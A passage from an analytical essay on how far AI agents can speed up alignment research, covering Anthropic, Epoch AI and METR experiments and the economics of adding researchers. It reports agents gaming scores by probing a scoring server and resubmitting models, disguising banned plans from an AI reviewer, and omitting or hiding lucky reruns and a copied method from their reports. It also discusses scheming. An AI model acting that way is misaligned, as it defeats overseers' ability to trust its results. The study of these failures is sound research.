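Leike stresses that this was alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what the models do. He also reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear measures of success, which include much of alignment research. To work around this, he suggests concentrating on areas where researchers can measure progress, as in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, or letting AIs try many ideas and then replicating the most interesting findings. He adds that judgments of research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. They could still be a large part of the difficulty, since a few of them can determine whether the rest of the work is useful.

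Greenblatt is less reassured by current models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says that AIs are more likely than his human colleagues to pretend to have finished a task or hide sloppy work. He sees this most when he pushes them to the limit of their abilities, which is also how companies would use them to automate research. Models can therefore improve steadily on a fixed set of tests while still having this problem on the hardest and most important tasks.

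### Does the estimate assume what it needs to prove?

The critic in the exchange with Greenblatt objected that his estimate begs the question because it starts with AIs aligned well enough to do hard-to-check conceptual research, and producing such AIs is a large part of what alignment research is for. The critic distinguished between current models, AIs that can do useful research on their own, and superintelligence, and thought it was a mistake to assume that methods that work on current models will work on autonomous researchers. An AI that can do open-ended conceptual work may already be capable enough to cause many of the problems people expect from superintelligence.

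Greenblatt replied that, if the critic accepts the rest of the estimate, the problem has become much smaller. Humans would have to align AIs of roughly human ability, which lack the most frightening properties of superintelligence, and could leave the rest to them. He thought this first step was feasible. He estimated about a 40% chance that such AIs would be scheming, meaning that they deliberately appear aligned while pursuing other aims, if developers made no special effort to prevent it. If they aren't scheming, researchers can test their behavior, learn from failures and try again, with help from AI labor. He thought that ordinary commercial development was unlikely to produce good enough alignment, but that modest extra effort plausibly could.

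These answers make the first step look possible but don't show that it will happen, and Greenblatt doesn't claim more. He told the critic that he would be skeptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3%, unless developers kept open the option of a long pause. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says the world isn't obviously on track to produce AIs aligned well enough for handoff. The two-month figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how quickly the later work could go if the earlier work succeeds. It doesn't include the calendar time the earlier work needs, which remains unknown.

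### The same labor also speeds up capabilities

The critic also objected that AI labor helps capabilities research at least as much as safety research. The critic saw no reason to think that models are more useful for safety, or that the remaining safety work is much smaller than the work needed to reach superintelligence. Companies also have stronger incentives to improve capabilities, so the critic expected safety to fall further behind and thought a halt was the most plausible way for it to catch up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. Its author spent about a week on the question and warns that the model behind the forecast is very uncertain.

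Greenblatt's estimate already assumes that capabilities work gets four times as much labor as alignment. He argues that the remaining fifth would still be an enormous amount, and that well-aligned AIs might recommend a different split or find ways to gain lead time. Whether a fifth is enough depends on how much alignment work each advance in capabilities requires. Redwood Research treats this work as a tax, measured as the effort needed to keep AIs trustworthy relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. An 80–20 split covers a tax of up to 25%. If the tax were 100%, a company would have to divide its effort equally, and an advance that takes a careless rival three months would take the company six. Redwood Research thinks the tax could be negligible or could reach ten times the capabilities effort. At the high end, the same advance would take 33 months.

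Even if AI labor speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, it shortens any gap between them in calendar time. Suppose that, at human speed, superintelligence is 20 years away and alignment needs 25. If AIs make both 50 times faster, superintelligence arrives in a little under five months and alignment takes six. Alignment is then about five weeks late instead of five years, and a company with a modest lead could wait for it without falling behind. If alignment research becomes only ten times faster while capabilities research becomes 50 times faster, alignment takes two and a half years and finishes about 25 months late.

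## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents real research problems and compared the results with human work. Two of these experiments, which Anthropic published in April and August, were about alignment. Both used problems where a computer could score every attempt.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision. This problem imitates a future in which humans must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, with a small, weak model standing in for the humans. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researcher must train a stronger model using only those labels and what the stronger model already knows. On the main task, both models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

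The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if a student model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. For example, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reached 70% with the teacher's labels would have a PGR of 0.5.

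Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. In the invented example, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents got a much better result in slightly less calendar time, but with much more labor. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also had the researchers' code to build on. The experiment shows how much a large amount of cheap labor can add in a week. Calculating a speedup would require knowing how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, which the experiment didn't measure.

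The agents did best when people gave each one a different starting idea. These ideas were deliberately vague, such as using tools that look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine received no starting ideas and soon settled on a few similar approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, that team still scored almost three times as high as the humans, but it fell well short of 0.97. The two teams were the same size, so a few sentences of human guidance probably prevented a lot of duplicated work. In development runs, however, agents made less progress with more detailed guidance, which required them to follow a fixed sequence of steps or start from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

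The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a math task, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found.

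Agents that can submit as often as they like will partly fit their methods to the test even without cheating, so new tasks are a better guide to what they achieved. On new tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point gain was within random noise. They suspect they applied the idea too crudely, and they tested only one method, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on commercial models. Still, the five days of work had not yet improved a commercial model.

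### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August experiment, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten known failures to fix, one at a time. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel until progress leveled off, for at most 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

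Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so the score was zero if any one benchmark did not improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gives the results for each failure.

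| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | says things it privately knows are false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
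| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
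| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

Quick feedback made this pace possible. Five agents that try about 160 methods in two days each complete roughly 30 rounds, or one about every hour and a half. But more attempts didn't guarantee more progress. The agents tried the most methods on sycophancy, yet closed the least of the gap there.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the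 ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans never saw how their ideas scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Researchers with the same 30 rounds of feedback might have done much better, and the study didn't measure how long they would have taken to match the agents. The agents were much cheaper, however. An agent used about $4 of model time per hour, and the researchers were paid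 $150.

Human direction mattered less than it had in April. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help. The shared literature survey may have replaced some of the human guidance, since removing it from a run on sycophancy lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents read one another's results lowered the share from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck.

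The August methods also held up better on new tests than the April ones. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case to Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimized for only one did not find a method that generalized.

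An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. None of the flagged methods are among the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might catch less cheating by agents that were.

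The most realistic test used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more promising for practical use than April's half-point gain on Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit used for the comparison, while Anthropic's own training had to serve many other purposes.

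Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure. Benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and rare or new failures may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, in which case an agent couldn't test a new fix every hour and a half.

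### Matching a new human idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization.

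Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5's report mentioned this only in passing and Sol's left it out, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything themselves.

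Newer models did better but didn't match the original paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble getting a known idea to work, as well as coming up with one.

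Lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the difference between Epoch AI's results and Anthropic's. The August agents' 160 or so half-hour training runs used about 80 hours of chip time per failure, far less than Epoch AI provided, although Epoch AI's task may have needed much longer runs. The agents' starting points seem to matter more. Anthropic's agents had a lot of room for improvement and could get far by adapting published techniques, while Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a method that was already strong. However, Epoch AI compared its agents with only one successful paper, and most human researchers given the same task might also have failed to match it.

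### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and full internet access. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

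Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. They also began with hypotheses similar to the human teams'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped the promising ones too early, and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

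More time and money would probably not have helped these agents. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and a 24-hour extension didn't fix either paper. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a score for training better research agents. They can't yet tell whether theirs was reliable, because it reviewed only bad papers and may reject everything.

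Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions in advance, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

The study covers only two questions. The graders had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. This study and Anthropic's August experiment both used Opus 4.8, which made fast progress when it received a score after each attempt but poor progress when it had to judge for itself which results mattered. The questions and software also differed, so the missing score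 may not fully explain the gap. Without a score, people may also fail to notice an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic concluded from its April experiment that designing good tests could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, since agents can supply plenty of ideas. Current models don't seem ready to design those tests. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill that Soares's kind of conceptual work would need.

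### Measured speedups

Only a few studies measure how much sooner people reach the same result with AI help. METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The speedup reflects the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all, and the task again had a clear score.

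The evidence from whole companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress during the period covered by Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. The situation may have changed between the two statements, since Google had released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But Kavukcuoglu did not give a measured speedup, and AI can be a major factor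 in progress without making it much faster.

In an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

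A doubling would be a large change for an industry that was already moving fast, though it is far below the twentyfold speedup Greenblatt expects from fully automated research. The estimate is also for capabilities research, and nobody has produced a similar one for alignment research as a whole. The experiments above suggest the speedup would vary widely between alignment problems. AI labor can already do a great deal in a few days when agents can easily measure each attempt and have known techniques to build on. There is much less evidence on open-ended research, and the few results so far are poor.

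### More agents or more time?

None of these experiments shows how the number of agents affects the speed of research. In April, both teams had nine agents, and the researchers plotted progress against the agents' total hours, so the chart doesn't distinguish adding agents from running the same ones longer. In August, Chen and colleagues used teams of five for each failure. They also ran teams of 12 on much larger models, but for a week and with a different scoring method, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of team size.

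None of them separately tested how much the same agents gain from a longer deadline. Kirgis and colleagues came closest when they granted a 24-hour extension, but they had not planned it and had no comparison group. April's 800 hours of work came from nine agents working for a little under four days each. The same total could come from 90 agents working for nine hours, or from one agent working for 33 days. Wen and colleagues tried only the nine-agent arrangement, so their result doesn't show whether the other two would also have reached 0.97.

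## How much progress more researchers add

Growth economists usually assume that progress depends on the number of researchers raised to some power. A common version of the formula, which goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, is

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The parallelization exponent is λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because some of the extra effort is wasted.

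The table shows what different exponents imply if everything else stays the same. The last column is for a research program that would take the original staff ten years.

| Exponent | Progress with twice the staff | Progress with 50 times the staff | Staff needed for 10 times the progress | Ten-year program with 50 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2× | 3.2× | 2,150× | 3.1 years |
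| 0.4 | 1.3× | 4.8× | 316× | 2.1 years |
| 0.7 | 1.6× | 15× | 27× | 8 months |
| 1 | 2× | 50× | 10× | 2.4 months |

A staff fifty times larger could finish the ten-year program in nine months only if the exponent were at least 0.66. Nine months is the longest lead Greenblatt considers for a company acting alone.

Nobody knows the right exponent for alignment. One participant in the online discussion of the slow-corporations thought experiment used 0.4, which was about the lowest value they had heard of and which they thought came from studies of software engineering. Figures from human research may be too pessimistic for AI, because a growing field often has to hire less able people, which lowers the measured exponent, while copies of a model are all equally able.

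The penalty applies to the number of researchers, not their speed. At an exponent of 0.4, fifty AIs at human speed make 4.8 times as much progress as one, but one AI running 50 times faster makes 50 times as much, ignoring time spent waiting. So the harder it is to divide research among workers, the more a company gains by running fewer copies faster, as far as its chips allow.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

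Trammell thinks any fixed exponent overstates how much extra researchers add. Even an exponent of 0.3 implies that a large enough staff could produce any rate of progress, including doubling a factory's productivity in ten minutes, which he considers impossible.

He proposes adding what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. One simple version replaces L in the formula with min(L, P), where P is the largest number of researchers that current tools can put to use.

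Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and tools that can support 10,000, and AI then raises the number of researchers to 50,000. With an exponent of 0.4, the original formula predicts 4.8 times as much progress, but the ceiling limits this to 2.5 times. Researchers beyond the first 10,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past progress that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell argues that the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and he distinguishes three cases:

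- If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling never gets in the way and the usual forecast stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

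Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the growth in researchers, so a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. But human research staffs grew slowly, and an AI company could multiply its staff within months. For an alignment team with a short lead, the long-run growth of the ceiling matters less than how high it is when the AI researchers arrive. Raising the ceiling also takes research, which would use up some of the lead.

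### Where the extra effort goes

Duplicated work is the most obvious loss. Some of it happens because rival companies keep their results secret, and AI researchers wouldn't change that. But agents on the same team also duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on a library for reading XML files and shared a log of their attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had both built the same two features. For the first feature, neither attempt had reached the log yet. For the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have seen the announcement only if it had reread the right note.

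Coordination takes effort too. According to Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of humans and AIs, the burden of communication grows with the square of team size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 researchers form 499,500. Organizations appoint managers so that most pairs don't have to talk directly. With one manager for every ten people at each level, 1,000 researchers need only 1,110 reporting lines, but a finding may have to pass through several managers to reach the person who needs it.

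AI teams can learn to organize themselves in this way. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies, with a "CEO" agent that hires the others. They imposed a time limit and rewarded only the team's overall result. During training, lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires on software-building tasks, and teams reviewed one another's work more often. The finished model scored higher as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Two other models without this training scored lower on 12 of 16 when they used the same team software, so training of this kind is a good example of parallelization technology.

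Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect by estimating how many distinct research ideas groups of agents proposed. Groups of three produced about 3.1 distinct ideas (1.03 per agent) and groups of seven about 3.3 (0.47 per agent), so the four extra agents added almost nothing, even though there were more ideas to find on the same topics.

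A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can cost when copies pool their judgments. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, then averaging n copies is as accurate as averaging this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies provide about as much evidence as nine independent judges, and no number of copies can provide more than ten would. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial share. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot whether a team would hit such a hard ceiling or keep gaining independent evidence as it grows.

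In alignment, shared errors could be worse than wasted effort. If every copy starts from the same mistaken idea of what makes an AI safe, running more of them will make the mistake look better supported.

AI teams also have advantages over human ones. New copies need no onboarding, and Trammell notes that they can share code and experiment logs directly. In the system Zarov and colleagues built, any agent can read the full record of a teammate's work. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

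He also thinks that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because developers can change a neural network much more than anyone can change a human brain. AI teams are much less diverse now. Developers can already mix different models and instructions, and *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that varied agents contribute information that identical ones don't. But such mixing may not produce the deeper differences in outlook that separate Soares's leading researchers, since most models learn from much the same human writing.

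### Trying many things at once

Wasted effort matters less when one success is enough. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews the economics of pursuing several approaches at once, starting with an example that Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. Each has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise, finishing takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force builds several prototypes at the same time and develops the best one. The last row of the table below extends Nelson's arithmetic to ten prototypes.

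| Prototypes built at once | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 months | $90 million |
| 2 | 51 months | $88 million |
| 5 | 42 months | $104 million |
| 10 | 40 months | $150 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money, and each one after that saves less time. Parallel search protects against choosing a bad approach, but no number of prototypes can bring the total below 40 months, because even the best design has to go through both stages.

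Scherer compares this with building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With at most three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80 million but the expected time rises to 66 months. Working in parallel makes more sense when the result is very valuable, and less sense when each failure teaches something useful for the next attempt. Cheap AI labor and a short lead favor parallel search. But if researchers can think of the right method only after seeing other methods fail, as Soares expects in alignment theory, parallel search loses much of its advantage.

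Parallel search helps most when a few attempts are worth far more than the rest. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations brings in 48% to 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. If it follows a heavy-tailed distribution in which ideas ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare, the best of 1,000 is worth about ten times as much as the best of ten.

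Scherer illustrates this with a simulated dartboard of 100 squares, most with small payoffs and a few with enormous ones. If each throw costs $6,000, a player with perfect aim would stop after about 22 throws, having hit every payoff worth more than that. A player who hits squares at random did best with 50 throws. Out of 100 random throws, about 36 are wasted on squares that an earlier throw had already hit.

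These results depend on each throw being independent. Scherer warns that an organization that favors certain approaches will hit the same squares more often and earn less. A thousand copies of one model are an extreme case of this. The players also know what each square is worth, but alignment researchers may not recognize the best method when they find it.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

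Several recent experiments have tested how results change with the number of agents. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran one, two, four or eight agents for 72 hours on 30 data science competitions. The agents worked in parallel, each on its own chip, and improved solutions from a shared pool. The scores below are the average percentage of human competitors the agents would have beaten, with a standard error of three to four points.

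| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in three hours what one achieved in 24, an eightfold speedup that corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. That seems implausibly high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single agent gets stuck refining a few similar solutions, while several agents keep a more varied pool of solutions. Going from four agents to eight added almost nothing after the first day, so a single exponent doesn't describe both steps.

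In the long run, most of the benefit of adding agents came from sharing. Eight agents that worked separately made fast progress at first, but after 72 hours they had hardly done better than one agent.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted their results with a formula for the score P of N agents after t hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from the data. The formula fits well, but it assumes that enough agents can reach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. Trammell rejects this assumption, and results from eight agents can't show whether it is true. Because every agent had its own chip, the experiment also can't show what happens when a company adds researchers but not computing power. *ENPIRE* (2026) has a similar limitation. Adding agents greatly shortened the search for a good way to control a robot, but every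 agent had its own robot.

Each additional agent helps less as the number of agents grows. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working separately already got between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 would bring, depending on the task. As the total grew from 10 to 20, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score with teams and 0.64% without them. With 100 agents, splitting them into several teams worked best, compared with running them all separately or as one big group.

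Results on AI research tasks are less consistent. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with a single agent on four tasks. The group did 21% better than the single agent on an algorithm design problem, but no better at improving the training of a small language model. Progress slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. Periodically discarding their session history helped them make progress again, and on one task a team that did this did 15% better than the parallel agents. Azoulay and colleagues found that scientific fields gain from newcomers who don't share old habits. A company can make an AI agent something like a newcomer at any time by clearing its history, although the agent keeps the assumptions it learned in training.

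On a similar language-model task, *AutoScientists* (2026) got better results from agents that organized themselves into three teams, one each for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached after 65. They also ran experiments in parallel, so the saving in calendar time was probably proportionally larger.

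Dividing up the work also helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where agents tried to make programs run faster on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced programs that took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3–33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience but had no roles. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles was worse than not sharing, perhaps because the agents all copied the same early success.

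Zarov and colleagues come closest to measuring calendar time. They compared a team of agents with a single agent that could produce as much text in total. The single agent got about four-fifths of the team's improvement, so most of the benefit came from more thinking rather than from using several agents. But the teams reached similar scores about three times as fast, based on calculated running times. If all nine agents were in use, that speedup corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The gains were largest on knowledge work that divides easily, and teams didn't help on coding benchmarks.

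Far larger groups can work on one problem. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is encouraging for alignment theory because it shows that many agents can contribute to deep conceptual work. But it doesn't show how much longer 100 agents would have taken, and nobody can yet check a theory of alignment the way mathematicians can check a proof.

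### Testing the exponent for alignment

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. For the problem, he suggests making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient.

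Much of what such a test needs already exists. People have competed for years to train NanoGPT as fast as possible, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 of their records into tasks for AI agents. It ran agents 6,840 times with different models, search methods and hints. METR (2026) used a low-budget version of the competition to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

The main difficulty is separating two causes of diminishing returns. Progress may slow because there are too many agents to work together well, or because they have already found the easy improvements. In *AutoScientists*, a single agent that started from the teams' best training program found no further improvement in 100 experiments. Adding agents at that point would have shown little gain, even if they had worked together perfectly. Every group therefore needs to start from the same place, with a lot of room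 for improvement.

In the full paper, Trammell also suggests using the history of NanoGPT records to study whether the improvements depend on one another. If they work independently, people could have found them all at once. If later ones help only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order. Researchers could ask the same question about the methods companies now use to align their models.

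For alignment, the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents would be a good starting point, since each already has a score and tests that the agents never see. Teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents could work on the same failure for 48 hours. Chen and colleagues reported $4 of model time per agent-hour, so running all four teams once would cost about $213,000, plus the chips for experiments. If ten times as many agents reached a given score in half the time, the exponent over that range would be about 0.3. If they needed a quarter of the time, it would be about 0.6.

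The test would need several rounds, because the result of any single run depends heavily on luck. Some teams should get more chips as they grow and others should share a fixed number, to separate the effect of extra researchers from that of extra computing power. Varying the deadline while keeping the total hours of work the same would also help, which Wen and colleagues didn't do.

Even a careful test of this kind would measure the exponent only for alignment problems that have scores. The exponent could be much lower for the conceptual work Soares has in mind. To measure it there, researchers could give teams of agents of different sizes an open question, such as those Kirgis and colleagues used, and have experts grade the answers without knowing how many agents worked on each. Current agents do so poorly on such questions that all the teams might fail, in which case measuring the exponent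 would require better models.

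## Experiments and observations that cannot be hurried

Even a small share of waiting greatly slows fast researchers. The table shows how long one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take AIs that work 50 times faster than people, depending on how much of the chunk is spent waiting for the outside world. With no waiting, it would take six months, but if 5% of it is waiting, it would take about 1.7 years.

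| Share spent waiting | Waiting | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 3 months | 5.9 months | 9 months |
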